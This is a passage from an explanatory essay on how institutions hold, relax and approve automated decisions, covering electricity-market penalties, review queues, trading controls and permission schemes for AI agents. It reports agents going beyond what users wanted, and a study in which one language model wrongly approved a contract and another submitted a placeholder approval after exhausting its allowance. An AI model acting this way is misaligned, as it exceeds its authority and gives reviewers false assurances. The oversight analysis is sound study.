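AEMO gives an example with two regions. One of them needs 300 megawatts (MW). Its own power station can supply 100, and the line from the other region can safely carry 150, so it is 50 MW short. The hourly penalty for each way of handling the shortfall is 50 MW multiplied by the price cap, which is $14,200 per megawatt-hour in the example, and by a factor. Overloading the line has a factor of 30, which gives a penalty of $21.3 million an hour. Leaving customers without power has a factor of 150 and a penalty of $106.5 million, and running the station beyond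 its maximum has a factor of 370 and a penalty of $262.7 million. The software overloads the line because that option has the lowest penalty.

AEMO's software uses the penalties to choose which limit to break, but nobody pays them. If they were included in the market price, one more megawatt in that region would appear to cost $426,050. The software therefore runs again with the line limit raised to just over 200 MW, which gives a price of $60. The stations keep their instructions from the first run.

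AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) sets out the order and gives reasons for it. The table shows some of the entries.

| Limit | Factor | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| How fast a generator can change its output | 1,155 | A physical limit of the plant |
| A generator's maximum available output | 370 | The capacity its owner has declared |
| "Satisfactory" network limits | 360 | Equipment, if something else on the grid fails |
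| Matching supply to demand in a region | 150 | Customers, who would otherwise lose power |
| "Secure" limits for stability | 35 | The grid's voltage and stability |
| "Secure" limits for heat | 30 | Lines that can usually stand an overload for well over five minutes |
| Frequency services | 4 to 10 | The grid's ability to recover from sudden changes |
| Limits on flows that lose the market money | 2 by default | The market's finances |

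The order contains serious value judgements. The operator would rather run a line hot for a few minutes than cut off customers, but would cut off customers rather than break a satisfactory limit. Having two kinds of network limit also addresses a weakness of penalties, which don't by themselves cap the size of a breach. The city could do the same with a seven-day deadline that can be relaxed and a ten-day deadline that almost never is.

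Penalties also add up, so several small breaches can outweigh a large one. The five services that help when frequency drops have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which total 37, or 148 for four generators. AEMO set the factor for cutting off customers at 150 so that the software would give up all of these services on four generators first.

The factors change from time to time. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice that in September 2025 added a limit for periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer schedule dated 2 December 2025.

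Sixteen days later, the market had the kind of breach these factors are meant for. *The violation of the ‘N>NIL_998_18’ constraint equation* (McArdle, 2025) shows the software exceeding a network limit in New South Wales at 19:10 on 18 December. Under AEMO's procedure, this means every alternative would have cost more once the penalties were included. Forecasts had shown the breach in advance, which is an advantage over the city's scheduler because people who know a conflict is coming have some time to look for another option.

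The rules require AEMO to consult market participants about the procedure and to report when limits are relaxed. AEMO also publishes quarterly counts of relaxed limits for Western Australia's separate market. AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) reports that the software relaxed at least one limit in about 30% of five-minute intervals between April and June 2025. Of the 9,127 relaxations, 8,817 concerned how fast plants could increase their output. These fell from 4,467 in May to 89 in June. A limit that is relaxed thousands of times a month probably doesn't describe the plants well, and without a published count, nobody outside the control room would know how often it happens.

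Even specialists find penalties hard to set. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* records three corrections in Western Australia within five weeks. On 30 October 2025, AEMO changed six values because the software was breaking limits it should have stayed within. On 5 November it changed others to stop the software from switching off plants that should have stayed on at their minimum level. On 4 December it made further changes for the same reason and put four of the October values back. Raising one penalty lowers the relative penalty for breaking every other limit, so a correction can easily cause trouble elsewhere.

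### Investment advice that has to stop

An investor can usually wait when no option is suitable. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the details of the EU's main law on investment services, applies to firms that give advice or manage a client's portfolio. They must not recommend anything or decide to trade if none of their services or products is suitable. A suitable product fits the client's objectives and risk tolerance, cannot cause losses the client is unable to bear, and carries risks the client can understand. A firm that lacks the information to judge this must not recommend anything either.

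A client might want a return of 6% a year, need the money in 12 months and be unable to afford any loss. A weighted score would still rank some fund first, but the rule prevents the firm from recommending it.

Under the same article, a firm's responsibility is no smaller when software gives the advice. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) suggest that online questionnaires alert clients to contradictory answers or flag them for the firm to follow up. This would catch some typing errors before they leave a client with no suitable product. A firm should also be able to detect errors in its algorithm and suspend the advice if they could make it unsuitable. An automated adviser with five model portfolios will run out of suitable options sooner than a person who can choose from the whole market, so a refusal may be due more to the firm's small range of portfolios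 than to the client's requirements.

The one exception is that a client may change their sustainability preferences if no product meets them, and the firm must record the decision and the reasons. ESMA's guidelines limit the change to that piece of advice, so the client's general profile stays the same. This seems a good model for relaxing a limit, because the person who set the limit makes the decision, openly and for one case. Its weakness is that the firm explaining the choice to the client has an interest in making a sale.

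Refusal also does fairly little harm here, because the client can go to another firm or buy many simple products without advice, whereas a household cannot switch to another grid in the next five minutes.

### Changing a limit after seeing the result

An engineer who sees that no schedule qualifies can also see that raising the budget to £85,000 would select C, while extending the deadline to nine days would select B. Choosing which limit to loosen therefore means choosing the schedule. If he makes the change quietly, the log will later show a schedule that met all its limits, and nobody will know that there was a choice. JPMorgan's chief executive approved a temporary risk limit in 2012, but that change also came after the traders had exceeded the old limit. Lonkar requires organisations to fix weights, tolerances and acceptance limits before anyone examines the test results.

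Relaxing requirements for convenience can also produce a pattern that nobody chose. In the US drug survey, staff repeatedly merged or dropped population figures until the software found a solution. They kept all 20 of the broadest figures, such as those for each state and age group. All 71 they gave up involved race or Hispanic origin, usually in combination with state, age or sex. This needn't have been intentional, since a sample has the fewest respondents in small groups, but an official would want to know it before signing. The pattern is visible only because the staff recorded every change. Williams and Savitsky developed a method that treats such figures as targets with penalties for missing them, and shows which ones are blocking a solution. It let them match more of the figures under the same restrictions on respondents' weights.

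Changing a limit after a result is sometimes justified. The city had no reason to compare a £5,000 overspend with a two-day delay until the council cut the budget, and a conflict may be the first sign that a limit was badly chosen. Before she learns which contractor would benefit, the head of highways could choose between going £5,000 over budget and finishing two days late. The record should then give the old limit, the new one and her reason. If she wants the change to apply to later schedules, it should go back through review and signature.

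A stronger objection is that rigid limits can do harm in an emergency. If one of the holes is outside a hospital, it would be hard to defend leaving it open for a week over £5,000. The objection is right, and the remedy is to agree on an emergency procedure beforehand. AEMO's procedure lets it depart from its published factors during live operation to correct an unreasonable result, but it must notify the market when it sees that this may be necessary, or as soon as practicable afterwards. The notice is an important check because AEMO itself judges what is unreasonable.

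When a road is a danger to life, the city could let the duty engineer exceed the budget by up to £10,000 for that job only, and require a written explanation to the head of highways by the next morning. Schedule C could then start the same day.

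## How is a held decision kept safe and released?

If no emergency rule applies, the city's software issues a hold and the streets stay as they are. Cyclists keep swerving around the holes, and last week's patches get closer to failing. An official who leaves the case in her inbox until Friday has in effect chosen to leave the streets like this for four more days, even though she doesn't have to sign for that choice.

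A hold therefore needs as careful a record as an approval. With the budget at £80,000 and the time limit at seven days, the city's record might look like this.

| Entry | The city's hold, Monday 9 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Unmet condition | No schedule meets both limits. C is £5,000 over budget and B is two days late |
| Who may resolve it | The head of highways, or her deputy if she has not opened the case by noon on Tuesday |
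| What reopens it | More money, a new schedule from a contractor, or a newly signed limit |
| Deadline | Thursday noon, because the engineers expect the oldest patches to fail at the weekend |
| At expiry | No schedule goes out. Crews fill the most dangerous holes under a standing order, and the case passes to the chief executive |

The events that reopen the case should be ones that software can detect. A new price in the contractor's file can restart the check automatically, but a condition like "when circumstances change" relies on somebody noticing the change. The deadline should depend on how quickly waiting does harm, so a hole outside a hospital needs a much shorter deadline than one in a cul-de-sac.

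### When nobody answers

If nobody objects by Thursday, the schedule should still be held, even though releasing it would keep the work moving. The head of highways may be silent because she is on holiday or has 40 other cases. If the log treats her silence as approval, a later auditor can't tell whether she examined the case. Someone could also get a doubtful schedule through by submitting it in her busiest week. In this case, the city already knows that the condition is unmet, because Schedule C costs £5,000 too much, and waiting until Thursday won't change that.

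A default action is better than waiting longer when the harm grows with time and the action leaves the real choice open. Filling the worst holes costs little and doesn't rule out any of the three schedules. Someone with authority also approved it in advance, so the crews aren't taking anyone's silence as approval.

The record should also show accurately how the case ended. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing AI agents that act on people's behalf. Under its rules, a case can end as cancelled, disputed or unresolved, but it can't count as fulfilled while a required fact is unknown or contested. Likewise, if crews fill only the worst holes, the city should not mark the repairs as done.

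### Approvals that arrive late

Suppose the contractor raises its price for schedule C to £88,000 on Wednesday, and on Thursday morning the head of highways finds another £5,000 and approves C. If her approval releases Monday's work order, the city may pay £3,000 that nobody authorised. If her approval instead raises the limit to £85,000 for this case and the software checks again, C fails because its new price is over the new limit, and the decision stays on hold.

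Suppose also that on Tuesday another contractor offered a seven-day schedule for £79,000. Rerunning the whole selection would reveal this offer, but rechecking only C would not. For software that ranks options, a full rerun is surely better, since it takes only some computing time.

Wang and colleagues require a fresh check of this kind before an agent does anything consequential. The system runs mandatory tests on the agent's authority, the policies that apply, the resources it needs and the evidence. Each test returns pass, fail or unknown, and together the results give one of four outcomes.

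| Outcome | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| DENY | Any test fails | The system neither carries out the action nor reserves anything for it |
| ESCALATE | Nothing fails, but a question of authority is open and the rules name a route for review | The case goes to an authorised reviewer, and the action stays blocked until it passes a fresh check |
| HOLD | The only open questions are ones the rules allow the system to wait for | The system records what would wake the case, a deadline and what happens at expiry |
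| ALLOW | Every test passes | The system may reserve what the action needs |

If more than one outcome applies, the one highest in the table takes precedence. For example, when an agent books a business trip, the booking gets a HOLD if the airline's price has not loaded. If it is also unclear whether the traveller's manager can approve business class, the booking gets an ESCALATE instead. If the fare is over a firm limit, the booking gets a DENY regardless of the other two conditions.

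Even after ALLOW, the system must reserve what it needs, such as the seat, and confirm that the versions it relied on are still current before it acts. When a manager approves the booking on Thursday, the system therefore runs it through the tests again, and a higher fare or a withdrawn permission can still stop it.

(Under these rules schedule C would get a DENY, because its price definitely breaks the limit. A schedule with a blank duration could get a HOLD. The city's own hold applies to the unfinished case as a whole, and not to any one schedule.)

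*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a different design, from the company The Faramesh Labs. The software first rewrites each request in a standard form, so that two requests to send the same email get the same digital fingerprint even if their fields are in a different order. It then checks the request against the current policies and the state of the system, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a person (an outcome called DEFER). While a request is deferred, identical requests wait for the same answer. Approval produces a signed permit, and the program that sends the email will not send it without one.

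Fatmi places the protection against stale approvals at the last step, and does not describe the approval as sending the request back to the start. The permit is tied to the request, the version of the policies and a fingerprint of the system's state, and the program rejects it if they no longer match. In Fatmi's example, the software defers an email under version 12 of the policies. If someone then tightens the policies or the state changes, the software denies the same request.

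This could be too strict. If the fingerprint covers the whole system, even an irrelevant change would void an approval that took a person an hour. The city would want the fingerprint to cover the contractor's price and the remaining budget, but not the bus timetable.

Neither design has much evidence behind it yet. Wang and colleagues have released data formats, a set of test cases and a small program that runs some of them, but they say this is not empirical validation. The test cases check selected decisions rather than a running system. Their method suggests further tests, such as delaying an approval, withdrawing permission during the wait, or sending the same action twice.

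Fatmi has tested Faramesh only in a benchmark on one computer. When 500 identical requests were waiting on one deferred action, all received the same answer, half of them within 2.1 milliseconds of the approval. All 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy failed. Fatmi also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal running, defined as the share of attempts that did not lead to an action without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means that about seven attempts in 10,000 did lead to one, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. The benchmark can't show whether people would resolve deferred requests sensibly or on time.

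### Thirty minutes to question a price

Australia's National Electricity Market has held suspect prices for review since 2006. The software that runs the market every five minutes sometimes sets a price from an obviously wrong figure, such as a reading from a failed sensor. Before the review existed, the rules gave the operator no way to correct such a price, according to *Removal of Performance Standard for Identifying Manifestly Incorrect Inputs* (2009), a decision by the AEMC, which makes the market's rules.

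Only the price is on hold. The power stations already have their instructions, and the next five-minute run goes ahead as usual. This keeps electricity flowing while staff decide, but correcting the price cannot undo a physical effect. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* describes one such effect, from August 2025. Because of a fault, one vendor's forecasts showed zero output for many generating units that were free to generate, and the unexpected power pushed the grid's frequency above its normal range for a considerable time.

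AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) explains how the software picks out suspect prices. It compares each region's price, and the flow of power between that region and its neighbours, with the figures from five minutes earlier. It flags the interval if both have changed by more than a set amount. In most regions, the price test for a current price $P_i$ and a previous price $P_{i-1}$ was

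$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{|P_i - P_{i-1}|}{\min(|P_i|, |P_{i-1}|)} > 3 & \text{if both prices are above \$20 in size} \\[2ex] |P_i - P_{i-1}| > \$60 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

AEMO then publishes a notice that the price is not firm. Staff have up to 30 minutes to reject it, and may do so only if an input looks manifestly wrong. AEMO replaces a rejected price with the price from the last interval that was not under review. If nobody decides in time, the original price stands. Because a steady fault looks normal after its first five minutes, the intervals that follow are also under review until staff decide the first one or its 30 minutes run out. Accepting the first price too quickly also ends the review of those later intervals.

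On the afternoon of 24 January 2021, AEMO lost some of the measurements that its software relies on. The price in Queensland jumped from $427 to $2,173 per megawatt-hour, and the flow on the main link with New South Wales changed by 454 megawatts, above the threshold of 240. The software correctly flagged the interval, but staff accepted the price. Rejecting it would have returned the price to about $427. Staff made the same mistake with another interval ten minutes later, and again on 27 January, after a protection scheme on the cable between Tasmania and the mainland had been switched off by accident.

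AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) reports that the software flagged 616 intervals in 2021, of which five had faulty prices. Staff rejected two of the five faulty prices and accepted the other three, along with all 611 sound prices, so they were right 99.5% of the time. Someone who accepted every price without looking would have been right 99.2% of the time.

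In 2020, the software flagged 376 intervals and none was faulty, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021). AEMO found no evidence that the procedure had been effective that year. That is fair, though no procedure could have proved effective in a year without faulty intervals. Nearly half of the false alarms involved a link between Victoria and South Australia, where generators often changed their bids suddenly. Another third involved a small link between Queensland and New South Wales, where negative prices made the software shift power back and forth. AEMO relaxed the thresholds for both links in July 2022.

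The market's rules once required more than half of flagged intervals to be faulty or to follow directly from a faulty one. In August 2006, 8.26% met this test, and a review the next year found that no change to the thresholds would bring the share above half. AEMC dropped the requirement in 2009. The operator at the time had pointed out that real events, such as a sudden change in bids, cause the same jumps far more often than faulty inputs do. It had also improved its data, which lowered the share by leaving fewer faults to find. Dropping the requirement seems right, since the easiest way for the operator to meet it would have been to make more mistakes. The industry supported the change only if the operator kept reporting how well the procedure worked.

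These numbers also help to explain why AEMO can treat silence as acceptance when the city should not. If prices had lapsed by default in 2021, up to 611 sound prices would have been replaced by older ones to correct five. Accepting by default is better unless a wrongly accepted price does more than about 122 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one. A flag in this market is only a suspicion, usually a mistaken one, whereas the city's hold follows from a limit that every schedule is known to break.

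The public record could be clearer about which prices someone examined. In one automatic notice (AEMO, 2024), the price for the five minutes ending at 17:10 on 24 April became firm at 17:35, half an hour after the interval began. According to the notice, AEMO had reviewed the interval and found no manifestly incorrect input. Staff may well have done so just before the deadline, but the timing would be the same if nobody had reached a decision.

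### Why AEMO changed the thresholds

The price and flow tests did not check the prices of the services that keep the grid's frequency steady, and two incorrect inputs affected those prices in 2022. The false requirements of August 2022 were an error of this kind. In July 2023, AEMO decided to add a check for such errors, as its *Amendment of automated procedures for determining a manifestly incorrect input* (2023) records. From December 2023, the software flagged any interval in which a region needed more than 500 MW of one of these services.

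This worked badly when the power lines were not in their usual state. The requirement depends on the largest single failure the grid must withstand. During line outages in northern New South Wales in March and April 2026, that failure was the loss of a link that often carried more than 800 MW. The high requirements were correct, but the software kept flagging them. By 7 April it had sent 6,650 notices that year, according to AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in Automated Procedures Expedited Consultation* (2026). Each review normally produces one notice when it opens and another when it closes, so this may represent about 3,300 intervals, more than five times as many as in all of 2021.

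AEMO doubled the threshold to 1,000 MW on 28 April after strong complaints from the industry. It had allowed one week for submissions and received none. The change made sense with more outages coming, but on its own it meant that a false requirement of 800 MW would no longer raise a flag, even when every line was working.

AEMO's *Amendment of Trigger Thresholds in Automated Procedures Consultation* (2026), which opened in June, went further and proposed new thresholds for prices, frequency services and the flows on several links, one of which was not yet in service. It also proposed temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions. These look the most promising, because AEMO could raise a threshold during an outage and restore it afterwards. AEMO published its decision in September.

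### What happens when cases arrive faster than people can review them?

AEMO's reviewers cannot build up a long backlog, because every case closes automatically after half an hour. Most institutions can't safely close cases this way. If 12 cases arrive each hour and reviewers clear 10, the queue grows by 16 cases in an eight-hour day. A case that arrives at the end of the first day has about 96 minutes of work ahead of it. By Friday evening, 80 cases are waiting, which is a full day's work.

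A deadline limits how long each case waits, but it doesn't reduce the overload. Suppose each case expires after an hour. Five hours into the first day, ten cases are waiting, and a new one can no longer reach a reviewer in time. From then on, about one case in six expires, and the expiry rule determines its outcome instead of a reviewer. Depending on the rule, expired cases either go through unchecked or lapse without anyone having considered the people who needed them.

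Matching the number of reviewers to the average number of cases is not enough, because cases tend to arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, with $\lambda$ cases arriving at random each hour and one team able to clear $\mu$, the average time from arrival to decision eventually settles at

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

With 12 arrivals an hour, the results are as follows.

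| Cases the team can clear per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps growing |
| 13 | 1 hour |
| 15 | 20 minutes |
| 18 | 10 minutes |

A team that can clear 15 cases an hour will be idle for a fifth of the time. Cutting its capacity to 13 would triple the average wait, though a manager looking for savings may see the idle time as waste.

A cheaper way to shorten the queue is to send fewer cases to it, as AEMO did by raising its thresholds. The institution can also start with the cases where delay does the most harm, instead of working in order of arrival. But the easiest way to shorten the queue is to spend less time on each case. Cutting each review from six minutes to five clears 12 cases an hour instead of 10, and nobody would notice the change in any single case.

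The person who causes a delay is seldom the one who suffers from it. The head of highways must answer for an overspend she approved, but probably not for a cyclist who breaks a wrist while the case is on hold. This gives her a reason to leave difficult cases undecided. In the electricity market, waiting harms the companies that buy and sell power, because they don't know for up to half an hour whether a price will stand. AEMO gave this uncertainty as one reason for wanting fewer false alarms.

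The pressure to release a held case depends on who is waiting. The electricity companies could complain at a forum on 7 April, and the new threshold was in force three weeks later. Under pressure from the trading side, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a risk model whose problems had not been fixed. Canada's visa applicants could compare waiting times on Reddit but had no comparable way to hurry the department. An institution that responds only to pressure will therefore tend to release the wrong cases first. Publishing the number of holds and the age of the oldest would at least make the cases under less pressure visible.

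The harm from a delay is harder to count than the harm from a bad approval, because an approval leaves a signature and an action to examine afterwards. Holding back the American lung score for another year might well have caused deaths, but nobody could have said whose. Comparing quick decisions with slow ones seldom shows how much harm delay causes either, because the slow cases were often more difficult to begin with.

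The city could collect better evidence by logging the date each street repair is put on hold and every injury and damage claim on that street during the hold. It could then compare those claims with claims from the same street in the weeks before the hold.

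## Can human approval keep up with fast automated systems?

A team that clears 15 held cases an hour could oversee the city's road repairs, but not a trading program that makes more than a thousand trades a second. With a system that fast, a person can only approve in advance the limits within which it may act.

Suppose the city lets its software send crews to fill single potholes as residents report them, day and night, and the head of highways signs a limit of £500 a job. She has approved thousands of jobs that she will never see. She has also given up the chance to notice problems that no limit covers, such as a crew blocking the gate of a fire station while doing a job within the £500 limit.

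A limit on each action doesn't limit the total either. Two hundred jobs at £490 each would cost £98,000 in a weekend, even though each one would be within the limit. She also needs a daily limit and somebody on duty who can stop all the jobs at once.

### How trading firms approve an algorithm

In share trading, people have for years approved algorithms in advance and left the checks on each order to automated systems. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys it or substantially updates it. The firm's systems then check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it reaches the market. Another control disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted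 orders immediately, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality".

People still approve single actions when a firm wants to override the checks. The firm may send an order that the checks have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

The US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5, 2010) requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Guidance issued in 2015 by FINRA, which supervises US brokers, recommends being able to disable an algorithm quickly, though the rule itself doesn't explicitly require a kill switch.

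### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US share trader, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 in a failure that began with how it released new software, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody checked it. The missed server still held a function that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on.

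When the market opened, orders that reached the missed server activated the old function. It was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but it kept going because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested the function. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

Limits should have stopped the unwanted trading even if no person could. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated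 the old function on those servers as well.

A manager asked to authorise Knight's new code could have read every line and found nothing wrong with it, because the failure came from a difference between what Knight meant to release and what was running. The city's lock on signed parameters is meant to prevent that kind of difference.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million. It also faulted the chief executive's annual certificate, which stated that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, but not that its controls complied. This wording let him sign without anyone having to establish whether the $2 million limit could stop an order.

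In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published a review of controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found that firms had made progress since its previous review in 2018, but it also found thin documentation and some compliance staff who knew too little about the technology to challenge the people building the algorithms. Bank supervisors would say that such staff cannot provide effective challenge, even if they are independent.

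### Allow, notify, ask or deny

Limits are harder to set for AI agents than for trading algorithms because agents take such varied actions. A limit on price or volume covers most of what can go wrong with a share order, but an agent may read a file in one step and email a customer in the next.

One simple limit is to give an agent no more power than the person it works for. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running scientific computations on shared machines, in which every agent acts under its user's identity and permissions. The user can also require approval for actions that change something.

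Developers usually sort actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much harm they could do. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a gate that denies some actions outright, allows others automatically, and sends the rest to a person. Many systems add a fourth option, in which the agent acts and then tells someone. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) get the same effect by letting a rule return duties, such as notifying someone, along with its decision.

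| Answer | Suitable for | A pothole agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Actions that do little harm and are easy to undo | Read the list of reported potholes |
| Notify | Actions that are easy to undo but that someone should know about | Move a crew's visit from Tuesday to Wednesday |
| Ask | Actions that are costly or hard to undo | Order £4,000 of asphalt |
| Deny | Actions that could do serious harm, whatever the reason | Switch off a junction's traffic signals |

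As with held cases, a denial should override any rule that would allow the action.

Sorting each action separately has the same weakness as limiting each job, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend containing the agent as well, for example by running it in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), restricting its network access and capping its spending. They say the designer's central challenge is to find the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job.

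### How often do people approve?

The "ask" tier works only if people read the prompts. Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts click "approve" by reflex, but they offer no measurements.

In March 2026, Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Like a low override rate, this doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

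Its figures on experience are more informative. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much as a trading firm does. (The people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start, so experience may not explain all of this.)

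Watching is a reasonable substitute for approval in programming, where most mistakes are easy to reverse, but it would work poorly for an agent that sends letters to patients.

Better evidence of fatigue comes from medicine, where software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Some overrides were surely right, since many alerts are irrelevant. But the drop with each extra reminder strongly suggests that the number of reminders also mattered.

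People do not ignore all warnings, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. For warnings about malware and phishing, the rate was below 25% in both browsers. The browsers had different designs and users, so the study can't establish exactly why their rates differed, but people are evidently more likely to heed warnings that are seldom wrong and hard to dismiss.

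The most promising remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic said in October 2025 that running its agent in a sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The sandbox also protects users who aren't paying attention, which a prompt can't do.

Anthropic's other remedy is a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those 52 cases are too few for a precise rate, and nobody has reported how many of them users would have caught if asked to approve each action, so the tests don't show whether the classifier works better than human approval.

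### Consent for an agent that shops

A shopping agent spends money while its owner is doing something else, so the shop and the bank need proof of what the owner agreed to. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised two open problems for regulators: how people can securely authorise an agent to make several transactions, and who should pay when one of them is a mistake or a fraud.

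Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records consent in digitally signed statements called mandates. A buyer who is present signs the basket, with the exact items and price. A buyer who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, stating what the agent may buy and under what conditions. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe took a similar approach that month with a payment token that works for a single shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

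Suppose a woman authorises her agent to spend up to £120 on two theatre tickets for Saturday. The agent buys two at £58 each, but both seats are behind a pillar. The mandate proves that the purchase was within her limits, so the theatre will probably keep the money. But the mandate doesn't prove that she would have agreed to those seats, and she would have refused them if she had been asked to approve the specific tickets before the agent bought them.

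This will matter more as agents take on larger sums. The FCA's Mills report of July 2026 predicts that agents will eventually manage people's finances "within agreed limits", according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). A price limit is easy to agree, but most of what people care about in a mortgage or a pension is much harder to put into a mandate.

### Software that gives the approvals

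Some companies may prefer to automate the approval too. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) tested whether language models could carry out the reviews that a large company requires before it buys, connects or builds a computer system.

A program generated 300 fictional projects. Each needed five or six reviews, on matters such as legal terms, security and readiness for use, so each model carried out 1,700 reviews. In each review, the model read the project's records and chose whether to approve the project, approve it with reservations, send it back for rework, suspend it or refuse it. To pass a review, the model also had to list exactly the right problems and remedies, quote the evidence exactly and stay within its authority. For comparison, Canale wrote a program that applied the same rules without AI.

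| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Rule program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the right decision | 100% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Reviews right in every respect | 95.0% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Projects with every review right | 76.9% | 42.3% | 24.7% | 100% |
| Wrongful approvals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The project scores are much lower than the review scores because a single faulty review makes the whole project fail. The strict scores also understate how well the models did. All 85 of Gemini's failures concerned evidence, and in 69 of them it had quoted the right values in a different order or number format.

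The two wrongful approvals are more worrying than the misquotations. Luna approved a contract that lacked a required data-processing agreement. DeepSeek ran out of its allowance and submitted a placeholder "go" for a project it should have refused. This is the same fault as treating an official's silence as consent.

The models were also inconsistent. When Canale ran 15 of the projects three more times, Gemini got every review right in all three runs for nine projects, Luna for three and DeepSeek for none.

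### Approving with conditions

A model could sometimes let a project continue despite an unresolved problem. Canale counted this as an authorised conditional decision only if the company's policy allowed someone to accept that problem and the model held an active mandate for that review. A separate tool checked both conditions before the approval took effect, and the problem stayed on the record as unresolved.

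One fictional project was a website for a personnel department's suppliers, with 1,000 users and a budget of €500,000. The operating instructions were only a draft, so Gemini approved the project on condition that someone approve the instructions before the launch. It also listed finishing them as a required action.

The models differed widely in how often they used this power. Gemini requested conditional approval 864 times, and the tool refused 466 of those requests. In the 391 reviews where all three models could have used it, Gemini did so in all 391, Luna in 347 and DeepSeek in 201. None of these choices broke the rules, because a model could always keep the original decision instead.

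But they matter to whoever signs the mandate. By signing, she would in effect have accepted every problem that the policy let anyone accept if the model was Gemini, and about half of them if it was DeepSeek. An approval of bounds should therefore name the model it covers and lapse when the company switches to another.

The tool also checked only that the model had written some condition, not whether the condition made sense, so "To be confirmed" would have passed.

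### How much can a company delegate?

The rule program's perfect score is the most useful result. The program had the facts in structured form and the rules as executable code, and under those conditions a company needs neither a person nor a language model to apply the rules. Canale acknowledges that the same set of rules produced both the projects and the correct answers, so the test measured whether software follows a policy, not whether the policy was good. The test also had no human reviewers for comparison.

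In real records, the information needed for approval may be spread across several files. Canale made two versions of one project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. One version deserved approval and the other needed rework because they differed in the status of the checks on a supplier, which was recorded in a separate data file. A person or machine reading only the documents could not have told the two versions apart.

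Delegating the easy cases may also save less work than it seems to. In Canale's illustration, software passes 20% of cases to people, and those cases had always taken twice as long as the average. People then keep 40% of the original work. If each case now takes half as long again, perhaps because the specialist has to work out what the software has already done, the share is

$$0.20 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 0.60$$

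These are assumptions, not measurements, but a manager who hears that software handles 80% of approvals should ask how many hours the other 20% take. The people who handle that 20% will also see only hard cases, so they will have fewer ordinary ones for comparison.

### Financial regulators disagree about the human in the loop

In 2026, financial regulators were considering whether a person should approve each action. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that AI agents had led firms to doubt the idea of a "human in the loop", and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for regulators worldwide, thought keeping overall accountability was more important than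 having a person approve each action.

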